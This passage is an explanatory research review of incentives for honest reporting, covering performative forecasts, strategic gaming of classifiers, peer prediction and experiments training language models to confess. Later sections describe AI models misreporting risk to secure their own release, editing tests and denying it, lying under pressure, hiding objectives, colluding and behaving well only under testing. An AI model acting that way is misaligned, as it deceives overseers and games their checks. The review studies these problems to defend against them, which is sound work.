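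Honest probabilities can also mislead if the categories are too broad. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes a company deciding whether to replace its software. The new system is more likely to exceed its target but more likely to fail badly. The full forecast slightly favors keeping the old system, but the new one looks better if the forecast combines minor and major failures. The paper proves that no scoring rule can reliably get a single expert to supply the simplest set of categories that leads to the right decision. Two experts can supply it if the second may split the first's categories and the first may then split them further in reply. The second earns a reward, taken from the first, if their split changes the decision and the reply doesn't change it back. This proof also assumes that the experts have no stake in the decision.

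### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

A published forecast can change the outcome without any decision maker in between. The crowdfunding website's best-scoring forecast, for example, overstated the chance of success by 20 points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask whether a better scoring rule could prevent this. Let $f(p)$ be the true probability after the expert publishes the forecast $p$. A forecast is self-consistent, and in this sense honest, if $f(p) = p$. The expected score is

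$$G(p) + G'(p)\,\big(f(p)-p\big).$$

At a self-consistent forecast, a small change in $p$ changes this score at the rate $G'(p)f'(p)$. As with the mayor's forecaster, the inaccuracy barely lowers the score at first, but making the outcome easier to predict raises it immediately. This gain vanishes only if the forecast has no influence at that point or $G$ is flat there, and for the quadratic rule $G$ is flat only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for smooth rules and under mild conditions on how influence varies, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at the edge of the scale.

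Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will survive a crisis, and worried readers withdraw their money. If a forecast of $p$ makes the chance of survival $0.72 + 0.1p$, the self-consistent forecast, which equals the chance it produces, is 80%. The newspaper would score best by forecasting about 84%, although the true chance would then be only 80.4%. If the forecast has more influence, so that the chance is $0.48 + 0.4p$, the self-consistent forecast is still 80%, but the newspaper would score best by forecasting certain survival, although the true chance would then be 88%.

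If $L$ is the most that the true probability can move per unit change in the forecast, the error of the best-scoring forecast satisfies

$$|p-f(p)| \le L\,\frac{|G'(p)|}{G''(p)}.$$

Under the quadratic rule, the right-hand side is $L\,|p-\tfrac12|$, so the error is at most 5 percentage points when $L = 0.1$. For events with two outcomes, other rules can make the error as small as desired. For instance, if the slope of $G$ is $e^{Kp}$, the bound is $L/K$, which shrinks as $K$ grows. But errors then matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues call it unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2.

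With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every pattern of influence of a given strength. In 948 random simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic rule, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

Self-consistent forecasts can differ greatly in their consequences. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank where announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would make that the actual chance. Under the quadratic rule, the 10% and 90% forecasts earn the same expected score, so the expert has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank.

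Repeated retraining, described in "Theory: models that change the data they are retrained on", can lead to a self-consistent forecast because it doesn't reward the forecaster for changing outcomes. A prediction market can also produce a nearly self-consistent forecast if each trader has little influence on the price.

### An AI system that advises on its own release

Suppose a developer asks a new model for the probability that releasing it would cause a serious incident within a month, and withholds the model if the answer is 10% or more. If release adds 0.01 to the model's reward and the developer uses the quadratic rule, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting any risk between 10% and 20% as just under 10%. Compensation would fix this if the developer could see the outcome, knew the stake and could offset it with a reward that affects the model's behaviour.

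No outcome is observed when the developer holds the model back, and a decision market's random choice would require it to release some models it believes are dangerous. Random choice is more practical for low-stakes, reversible decisions, such as which of two data mixtures to use in a small training run. Hudson shows that with several competing forecasters, the developer can restrict the random choice to options it finds acceptable and still get honest forecasts for those options.

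If the stake comes from a reward that the developer wrote, the developer knows it exactly and can cancel it during training. The stake is harder to measure if it comes from selection, for example when the developer keeps the versions whose forecasts allowed a release. A reward can offset a stake only by changing what the model reports, and a reward given after training has finished can't do that. The developer could train the model on forecasts about past releases, since their outcomes are already known. But Hudson warns that a model trained only on historical data may behave differently when it detects that its forecasts can influence events.

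The developer could use the results of its own safety tests as a proxy, and ask the model to forecast them before anyone runs the tests. It could then score the forecast whether or not it released the model. However, a model that can recognise a test may behave well enough during it to make a reassuring forecast come true. Having two copies of the model compete makes it easier to satisfy Hudson's assumption of shared knowledge, but the copies may also share a stake in being released.

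Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives a condition for honest advice when advisers can influence the evidence used to grade them. Honesty remains the best choice if

$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon.$$

Here $\gamma$ is how much more an honest report earns than a lie when the grading is independent, and $D$ is the adviser's stake in the decision. $L$ is how much the payment can vary with the grade, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the adviser's report can shift the probabilities of the grades. For the mayor's forecaster, $\varepsilon$ is zero, $D$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is $(0.5-p)^2$, so the condition fails for beliefs $p$ between 0.40 and 0.50.

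A larger reward can outweigh a stake in the decision, but it can't outweigh influence over the grading, because it multiplies $L$ as well as $\gamma$. Suppose honesty earns 0.09 more than a particular lie, the stake is 0.2 and $L = 1$. With independent grading, the developer has to multiply the reward by a little over 2.2. If the model's report can shift the grading probabilities by 2 percentage points, the multiplier has to exceed 4. At 4.5 percentage points, $2L\varepsilon$ equals the whole margin of 0.09, and no multiplier can satisfy the condition.

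## Experiments with people who gain by misreporting

The theory assumes that people work out which lies benefit them and then tell those lies. Experimenters can test this by giving people a known stake, changing the rule and measuring how far the reports move from the truth. In one of the largest tests, an app in Nairobi paid people according to how they used their phones. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) believe this was the first study to deploy rules trained to account for gaming and test them on real people.

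### An app that paid people for looking rich

Many Kenyan lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. One fraudster spent months working out a lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented researchers studying this kind of manipulation from making loans, so their app paid people for appearing to have a particular trait. The researchers recruited 1,557 adults, and the app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made.

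In some weeks the app paid a flat amount, which showed how people used their phones when their pay didn't depend on it. In others it paid for a single behaviour, with the behaviour and the rate chosen at random. One offer was 12 shillings, about 12 US cents, for each incoming call. In the last phase, users could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high-income or intelligent. The app calculated these payments with either a standard formula or a "strategy-robust" one that allowed for gaming. It showed the formula to some users, chosen at random, and told the others only which trait it rewarded.

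The payments for single behaviours measured how hard each one was to fake. Björkegren and colleagues assume that the cost of faking grows with the square of the change. Someone who naturally makes $x_0$ calls a week, and earns $\beta$ cents for each call, then chooses the number $x$ that maximises

$$\beta x - \frac{c}{2}(x-x_0)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = x_0 + \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

They estimated $c$ at 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A payment of one cent per text or call therefore produces about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Receiving a call was more than twice as hard to fake as making one.

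If everyone faked to the same extent, the learner could simply subtract the difference, as the examiners did by raising the cutoff. But people at the 90th percentile of ability found faking twice as easy as those at the 10th, so a high number of calls could indicate either a high income or a talent for faking. The strategy-robust method chooses its formula by predicting what people will do once the formula is in use:

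$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y_i-\alpha-\beta^\top(x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $y_i$ is the payment that person $i$ should get, $x_i$ is their natural behaviour and $C_i$ contains their costs of faking. The standard method, a form of linear regression called LASSO, leaves out the term $C_i^{-1}\beta$.

The standard formula for income deducted 0.40 shillings for every text sent, because people with higher incomes sent fewer. Based on the estimated costs, a typical user would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust formula cut the deduction to 0.11 shillings, which would reduce texts by only about three a week, and added a similar deduction for evening texts, which are harder to fake. It rewarded outgoing calls almost as much as the standard formula did.

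### What disclosure cost

The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars across all the traits. The error is the difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them based on their true traits.

| Formula | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. The robust formula's error was 11% higher when disclosed than when secret, and 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard formula. When both were disclosed, the robust formula's error was 11% lower than the standard formula's. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. For income alone, the difference was not statistically significant.

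*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) put the loss from disclosure at 23% for the standard formula and about 8% for the robust one. A later version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), put it at 17% and 6%. An online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) repeats the errors in the table.

The appendix also reports a check that excludes users whom the app had previously paid for any single behaviour in the formula. The disclosed robust formula still beat the disclosed standard one, by 12%. But disclosure no longer increased the standard formula's error, which was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed. The secret figure is imprecise in this smaller sample, so the check doesn't refute the 23%, but it makes the size of the harm from disclosure less certain than the advantage of the robust formula.

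That advantage may also be larger than it would be for a typical trait. The researchers chose traits partly because the two methods produced different formulas for them, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so even without gaming, the app's income formula could hardly do better than paying everybody the same amount. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a strong predictor would work once its formula was disclosed.

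### Less gaming than the model predicted

The researchers' model of behaviour predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard formula, far above the actual $4.64. It predicted $4.02 for the robust formula, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that their method works by avoiding formulas that are easy to game, and that it may not need precise estimates of the costs.

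They tested this by asking 171 people, mostly online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The costs implied by these guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations, however, using the guesses improved the income formula about 80% as much as using the measured costs did. The guesses did not improve the intelligence formula, but the measured costs hardly improved it either.

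Keeping the formula secret worked fairly well. When users knew only which trait the app was meant to detect, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the formula. When they could see the formula, 75% went in the rewarded direction, though few of these changes were statistically significant on their own. Users had little chance to learn a secret formula. Each challenge lasted less than a week, whereas the fraudster with the SIM cards had months, and nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later faced a secret challenge for it.

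The researchers also used the measured costs to simulate a lender that keeps retraining its formula on gamed data. Retraining performed almost as well as the robust method after about four rounds, then got worse. When the formula predicted intelligence, retraining eventually did worse than never retraining.

### Lying to a regression line

Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012), in *Strategic behavior in regressions*, tested 96 students in Valencia on the kind of lie told by the store managers in the regression example, who misreported a number rather than changing their behaviour as the phone users did. Each student belonged to a group of eight with publicly known incomes of 2, 4 and so on up to 16. In each of 48 rounds, every student privately learned a "contribution", equal to their income plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, and reported a number between 0 and 24. A computer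 fitted a line to the reports and paid each student 5 points minus the distance between the line's prediction and their true contribution, or nothing if the distance was more than 5.

Half of the groups faced ordinary least squares and the other half faced the resistant line, which is strategyproof. Reports differed from the truth by an average of 2.79 under least squares and 1.32 under the resistant line. The gap was widest for students with an income of 16, at 4.23 compared with 1.48.

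These lies biased the least-squares line, whose average slope was 0.80 instead of the true 1. It predicted a contribution of about 14.3 for an income of 16, and about 3.1 for an income of 2. The resistant line's average slope was 0.96, not significantly different from 1. Students earned 2.91 points a round under least squares and 3.26 under the resistant line. They would have earned about 3.6 under least squares if everyone had been honest, so the group lost more from lying than any member gained. The published version of *Strategic behavior in regressions* (2014) is more cautious about earnings and says only that students never earned less under the resistant line.

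Neither group behaved quite as the theory predicts. Under the resistant line, students couldn't gain by lying, but they still misreported, perhaps because they didn't realise this. Under least squares, they lied less than fully informed players would have. A line can pass through at most two of eight scattered points, so in the stable outcome at least six students would report 0 or 24 to pull the line towards them. If contributions equalled incomes, the average misreport would then be at least 4.75. But the students didn't know each other's contributions, which made such extreme reports riskier.

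The instructions may have affected the comparison too. Students who faced least squares read two worked examples in which a false report raised the liar's earnings, in one case from 0.7 to 3.9 points.

### Payments for honesty

Peer prediction is supposed to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which groups of people repeatedly played a game in real time. The players learned to coordinate on answers that revealed nothing about what they had seen, even in versions of the game where some of these uninformative equilibria were undesirable or didn't exist. Most players were consistently truthful without peer prediction, but its payments gave them a reason to lie.

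The experiment confirms the theorists' worry about players agreeing without looking. It doesn't test whether peer prediction can overcome a stake in the outcome, because the players who told the truth without peer prediction had no reason to misreport. It also doesn't test the multi-question scores.

The Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted, has done better in some tests. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognise those was wrong. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items than control groups did, even when the experimenters also gave them an incentive to exaggerate. The experiment directly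 tested whether the score could counter a stake in misreporting, though that stake was a payment rather than an interest in how somebody would use the answers.

Some participants received the payments without being told how the scoring worked. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the payments themselves. Explanations can even make reports less accurate: with one widely used payment rule for probability forecasts, people report less truthfully when experimenters explain the exact incentives than when they withhold them.

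Later tests of the truth serum had mixed results. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, point out that earlier experiments were small, although the proof requires a very large group. They found that the method improved honesty in large surveys where they knew how honest answers should be distributed overall. But Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, failed to replicate an earlier effect on opinion ratings. People who earned truth-serum payments gave much the same answers as people paid only for taking part. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, because respondents who gain nothing by misstating an opinion may have been honest already.

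### When somebody will act on the report

People slant their reports when they expect those reports to affect a decision. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, by Björkegren and colleagues, describes an Indonesian experiment in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to understate their ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey, so as to look poorer. It also cites work by Hussam and colleagues, who asked people to judge others in their community. The judges favoured friends and family when they believed their answers would determine who got a grant.

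People who report for a living also misreport when their income depends on it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to submit pollution audits to the regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

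Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant. According to the repeat measurements, the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as the mayor's forecaster would adjust a forecast just enough to change the decision. The reform made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

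This is the strongest evidence that changing a reporter's incentives can make reports more honest, because the auditors had a real stake and the researchers could measure the truth. But the trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally gave them less reason to please the plant, while repeat measurements made lies easier to catch. A developer that hires an outside company to test its AI model creates a similar conflict of interest, and could address it in the same ways.

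### Language models as strategic advisers

Applicants who can't work out how to respond to a classifier may ask a chatbot. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) simulates this for hiring, loans, school admissions, personal income and public assistance. Language models advised applicants with varied profiles on where to put their effort. The researchers then compared the advice with the best responses in theoretical models of strategic classification.

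The advice usually moved applicants' scores in the direction the theory predicted, but it didn't raise them as far as possible. It also spread effort more evenly across features, whereas a calculating applicant would concentrate on those with the highest return. The simulated applicants thus resembled the Kenyan phone users, who broadly followed the incentives but did less damage than the model predicted.

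No real applicants took part, so the study can't show whether people would follow the advice. It does suggest that strategic behaviour will change as the models advising applicants improve. The study's models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current ones. A current model that can write and run code could calculate the best response directly. A bank that set its cutoff by observing unaided applicants might underestimate how much its next applicants would game the cutoff.

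### From human subjects to AI raters

Human error did much to limit the damage in these experiments. Phone users guessed wrongly about secret formulas, and students didn't fully exploit least squares. An AI rater can learn to exploit a scoring rule in training without understanding it, and it can try far more reports than a student could in 48 rounds. The modest gaming in Nairobi is therefore a poor guide to how much a trained rater would game its score.

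Human raters also differ from one another in ways that copies of one model may not. If every copy shifted its reports by the same amount, a developer who knew the amount could correct for it. But the copies would also share their mistakes, which would undermine peer prediction.

To measure the shift, a developer could copy the Kenyan design by rewarding a model for one behaviour at a time and comparing the results with its behaviour when nothing was at stake. A week of payments for text messages changes little else about a person, but rewarding a model means training it further, which might alter the tendencies the developer wanted to measure. The comparison could also mislead if the model detected that it was being tested.

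The experiments with the clearest results had a way of checking the truth, such as repeat measurements or invented brand names. Developers often want AI raters for work that nobody can easily check. They could adapt the use of invented brand names by planting known errors in some of the answers a model grades, but a rater that learned to recognise those errors could be strict with them and lenient everywhere else.

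## Experiments that train language models to report truthfully

A developer who can't check an AI rater's work could reward the rater by peer prediction, which scores reports against each other. Qiu and colleagues tried this with language models that wrote answers several hundred words long. Their method needs an "expert", a language model that can be much weaker than the models it scores, but it doesn't need the right answers.

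### Scoring an answer by what it reveals

Several models, called participants, answer the same question separately. The expert estimates how likely one participant was to write its answer, then reads another participant's answer and makes the estimate again. The participant whose answer the expert has just read earns the increase, on a logarithmic scale. The total score of participant $s$ is

$$S_s=\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\big[\log \Pr{}_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr{}_j(A_t)\big],$$

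where $A_s$ is its own answer, $A_t$ is the answer of participant $t$, and $\Pr_j$ is the probability according to expert $j$.

The two medical raters from the section on peer prediction are each right 80% of the time. If the expert knows this and one rater says "correct", the expert's estimate that the other will say "correct" rises from 50% to 68%. The first rater then earns $\ln(0.68/0.5)$, or 0.31, if the other says "correct", and $\ln(0.32/0.5)$, or $-0.45$, otherwise. On average, a rater earns 0.07 by reporting honestly and $-0.21$ by lying. If both raters always say "correct", the expert can predict each report without seeing the other, so the raters earn nothing.

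When answers are long, the expert first reads three earlier questions and both participants' answers to them. It then computes the probability of the exact text the other participant wrote, with and without seeing the answer being evaluated.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The average score equals the mutual information between two answers, and a participant can't increase this by distorting its own answer.

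### Participants with different beliefs

Models trained on different data won't share a prior. A further theorem therefore assumes only that the priors of all participants and experts are independent draws from the same distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no participant can then expect to gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying when the others are honest, provided that the number of experts and the number of participants are both at least

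$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\log\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $I_0$ limits how informative one participant's answer can be about another's, $L_0$ limits how far two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. A participant might gain by tailoring a lie to one expert's unusual beliefs, but such quirks average out in a large group.

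The group may have to be very large. If $I_0+L_0=2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, a question with four possible answers requires about 1,500 experts and as many participants. If the answer can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, the requirement rises to about 1.6 million of each. The proof has $\varepsilon^2$ in one term where the theorem has $\varepsilon$, and using $\varepsilon^2$ would make both numbers roughly ten times larger. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the theorem can't explain results from experiments with a handful of experts and often only four participants.

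### Recovering accuracy with a very small expert

For these experiments, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law, and rewrote them to require free-form answers. They used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To restore its accuracy, they had four copies of the original model answer questions, one of which was told to deceive, and an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. They then trained the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs of answers to make the higher-scoring answer in each pair more probable and the lower-scoring one less probable. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a language model's grades of answer quality instead recovered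 less, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

The result shows that a very weak model can supply a useful training signal, but the test was fairly easy. Three of the four copies were honest, so honest answers were in the majority. The researchers also fixed the pairs in advance, so the model couldn't try new answers and learn which ones fooled the expert. And the model had no stake, since nothing rewarded it for lying. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the peer score could outweigh a reason to deceive.

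### Weak experts and strong participants

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could tell honest models from deceptive ones without training. Each comparison used copies of one model, some instructed to answer honestly and others to give false but very convincing answers. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, presumably because they gave convincing falsehoods good grades. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and generally worked better as the size gap widened.

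The proposed reason is that a weak expert relies more on what it reads. Suppose an expert that can solve a problem itself gives another participant's answer a 90% chance. Reading an honest answer might raise this to 95%, and reading a false one might lower it to 85%, so the scores are 0.05 and $-0.06$. An expert that can't solve the problem might start at 25%, rise to 68% after reading an honest answer, and drop to 10% after reading a false one. The scores are then 1.00 and $-0.92$, which makes the false answer much easier to spot.

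The detailed results only partly fit this explanation. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters and participants of 3 billion, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions, as the explanation predicts. But it did so on only 44% with a 3-billion expert and 7-billion participants, and on 81% with a 7-billion expert and 1.5-billion participants, so something other than relative size must matter too. In another test, with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between peer scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion expert and $-0.16$ with a 7-billion one. An ordinary 7-billion judge reached 0.24, so a developer with a capable and trustworthy judge may do better by asking it directly.

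The correlation between average peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across domains within mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and $-0.56$ in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior beliefs differ less in science and mathematics. If so, the method works worst on the kinds of question where raters are most likely to disagree.

Models may deceive differently when told to than when they have learned to on their own, so the researchers repeated the test with a model that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. They saw the same trend. The trend also held when they mixed three model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, to check that the score wasn't just rewarding similarity to the majority.

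Collusion is a harder problem, and the theorems don't cover it. In a group of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the group was deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, a participant still scored higher on average by being honest, even when most of the group was deceptive. But these participants were following separate instructions to deceive, and nothing made them give the same false answer. Models that coordinated on one false answer would predict each other better, so real collusion could raise their scores more than these tests suggest.

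### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, do without an expert. One model generates answers, and several others judge each answer "correct" or "wrong". The judges earn rewards according to the determinant rule from "Theory: rewarding honest answers that nobody can check". If the tables $M_1^{ij}$ and $M_2^{ij}$ count the combinations of verdicts from judges $i$ and $j$ in the two batches of questions, judge $i$ receives

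$$p_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\det\big(M_1^{ij}\big)\,\det\big(M_2^{ij}\big).$$

After each round, the method makes a judge more likely to give the verdicts that earned more. It does this by adjusting the verdict probabilities, not the weights of the underlying language models. The majority verdict then serves as feedback for the generator.

Chen and colleagues give three guarantees. First, as under the original determinant rule, honesty maximises a judge's expected reward whatever the other judges do. Second, over $T$ rounds, a judge's average shortfall in reward against the best fixed policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Third, the judges' policies converge to an equilibrium in which they all report honestly.

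The guarantees about learning assume that the judges start near an honest policy and stay there. The game has dishonest equilibria elsewhere. For example, if every judge always says "correct", all the determinants are zero, and no judge can raise its reward by changing only its own verdicts. The theorem's claim that the honest equilibrium is unique can therefore hold only within the neighbourhood where the judges start. It doesn't show that the game would make a group of dishonest models honest.

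Three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, played ten rounds on sets of eight questions. The table compares the accuracy of their majority verdict with that of the best alternative method, which also uses a majority vote, and that of the best single judge before the game. ARC has school science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

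| Benchmark | Best alternative method | Best single judge before the game | Majority after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The gains over the alternative methods reach 11 percentage points, but part of that comes from weak judges catching up with a strong one. On ARC-Challenge, one judge rose from 57% to 86%, while the judge that started out best rose from 83% to 85%. On GPQA, even the improved result is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The experiment shows that the game can pool knowledge, which is useful, but it doesn't test honesty under pressure, because none of the models had instructions or a reason to deceive.

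The two methods rest on different assumptions. Qiu and colleagues' method requires the other participants and the experts to be honest, and either a shared prior or a large group with priors from one distribution, but it can handle free text and a single question. Peer Elicitation Games, like the determinant rule they use, require neither a shared prior nor honest peers. However, they handle only yes-or-no verdicts and require similar questions and judges whose strategies stay the same across those questions.

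They also assume that the judges' verdicts are independent once the truth is known. Chen and colleagues justify this by running the judges separately, but separate models can still share mistakes. One of their judges was a Qwen model that also generated the answers, and another was a distilled version of a Qwen model. If related judges make the same mistake, the determinant rewards them for it. A judge may also favour its own answers, which "Measurements of language models judging their own work" covers.

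Researchers can also apply peer prediction to the documents that a model draws on, whose owners may well have a stake in the model's output. Jiang et al., in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, split a draft summary into claims and identify what each source says about each claim. They then score the sources for informative agreement and drop the unreliable ones before rewriting the summary. This made the summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate.

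### When an admission costs the model reward

A developer might ask a model directly whether it has behaved well, but models don't always answer honestly when they have a reason not to. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that most leading models did well on tests of truthfulness but often lied under pressure.

Training can accidentally push a model to report falsely. Suppose a coding model can't solve a problem, so it edits the tests to make its program pass, and then has to report whether it followed the rules. The grader gives 1 point for a program it accepts, and without an admission, it detects the edit 20% of the time. The model gets 0 if it admits the edit and an average of 0.8 if it denies it, so training will make denials more frequent.

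The developer could offer a bonus of 0.9 for an admission, so that a model that broke the rules would get more reward for admitting it than for denying it. But a model that tried honestly and failed would still get 0, so training would now encourage the model to break the rules and then confess.

Scoring the report separately, as OpenAI did with its confessions, avoids both problems. Suppose a judge always accepts a true admission and catches a false denial 20% of the time. An admission then scores 1 and a false denial averages 0.8, so training favours the admission. The judge doesn't have to be very good at catching lies, as long as true reports score higher on average than false ones. If it rejects true admissions more often than it catches false denials, training favours the denial.

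Separate scoring doesn't stop the cheating, which still earns 0.8. It also limits what the developer can do with the reports. The developer can safely fix the tests so that the model can't edit them, but if the developer starts penalising the model for the edits it admits to, admitting an edit lowers its reward again.

In one of OpenAI's experiments, a model learned to trick a weak grader about how many words its lines contained, but the rate at which it confessed to this rose towards 100%, as the incentive analysis predicts. However, OpenAI didn't repeat the run without confession training, and in its other tests the model already confessed fairly well before that training, so it's hard to say how much the separate score contributed.

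*Avoiding AI Deception* found that training a model against a lie detector can teach it either to be honest or to tell lies that the detector misses. A developer could also promise a model something in return for disclosing its aims, but Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that the model might reasonably doubt that the offer is genuine.

### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

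In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used examples of honesty instead of rewards. They wrote two short conversations about each of 385 school-level questions and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on all 770. In one conversation, the model answers correctly and, when the user asks, confirms that the answer was true. In the other, it gives a false answer and then admits that the answer was false.

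The researchers then gave the model long tasks unrelated to school questions. They also gave it a hidden objective, such as booking flights on one airline even when others were far cheaper, and told it to keep the objective secret. In control runs, it had only the user's request. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and, if so, what it was.

Before the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted it. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. In the control runs, the model claimed a nonexistent objective at most 1% of the time. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, up from none before the fine-tuning. When the researchers gave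 the model an innocent cover story to use, the share of details it revealed stayed the same in three of the four tasks.

The fine-tuning did not significantly change how often the model achieved its hidden objective, so it helps detect misbehaviour but not prevent it. The improvement may also be smaller for models that already disclose more. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, disclosed up to 40% of the details without any fine-tuning.

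The method depends on training the model to give false answers as well as to admit them. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, showing it the false answers as context, later questioning recovered no details on any task. They suggest this is because the model had little dishonesty to correct. GPT-4.1 already judged its own answers correctly 99% of the time when asked, but training it only to give false answers cut this to 72%. Training it to do both may therefore change its honesty more than training it to make admissions it would have made anyway.

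The effect also depends on what the model believes. The researchers repeated the training with questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Most of the effect disappeared when the admissions followed the right answers, which the model didn't believe, but much of it came back when they followed the model's mistaken beliefs.

The experiment's main weakness is that the model's only reason to keep the secret was an instruction, so a less obedient model would also reveal more. The fine-tuned model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but probably wasn't the main cause. They also caution that it may be harder to get a model to reveal objectives it acquired in training, which would include any habit of denial that training had rewarded.

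### Replications and failures

Similar training partly succeeded in an Anthropic study in late 2025. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate of a set of dishonest models from 27% to 52%, and fine-tuning combined with prompting them to be honest raised it to 65%.

In spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li repeated the GPT-4.1 experiment and tried to remove a side effect. The original training had made the model get 43% of questions wrong on a set of factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly. They replaced the invented false answers with mistakes that GPT-4.1 really makes. This reduced the error rate to 11%, close to the 9% they measured for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning.

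But most of the gain in honesty also disappeared. In one test, the model was told to defend its answer and conceal any mistake, and the researchers measured how much more often it disowned wrong answers than right ones. The difference was 48 percentage points after training on invented answers and 5 points after training on real mistakes, which was no better than without training. The model trained on invented answers again scored almost perfectly at detecting hidden objectives, so the original finding held up. However, two of the three researchers had also worked on the original study, and both studies used the same model.

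The researchers don't know why real mistakes work so badly. Mistakes that the model made only occasionally worked no better than those it made most of the time. This is evidence against the natural explanation that the model believes its own mistakes, and so isn't being honest when it disowns them.

Because of the side effect, Chaurasia and colleagues consider the original method suitable only for auditing. A developer could leave the working model unchanged and question a fine-tuned copy about what the working model had done. Li and colleagues had tried this, and the copy detected hidden objectives almost as well, but it revealed fewer details and no longer resisted the cover story.

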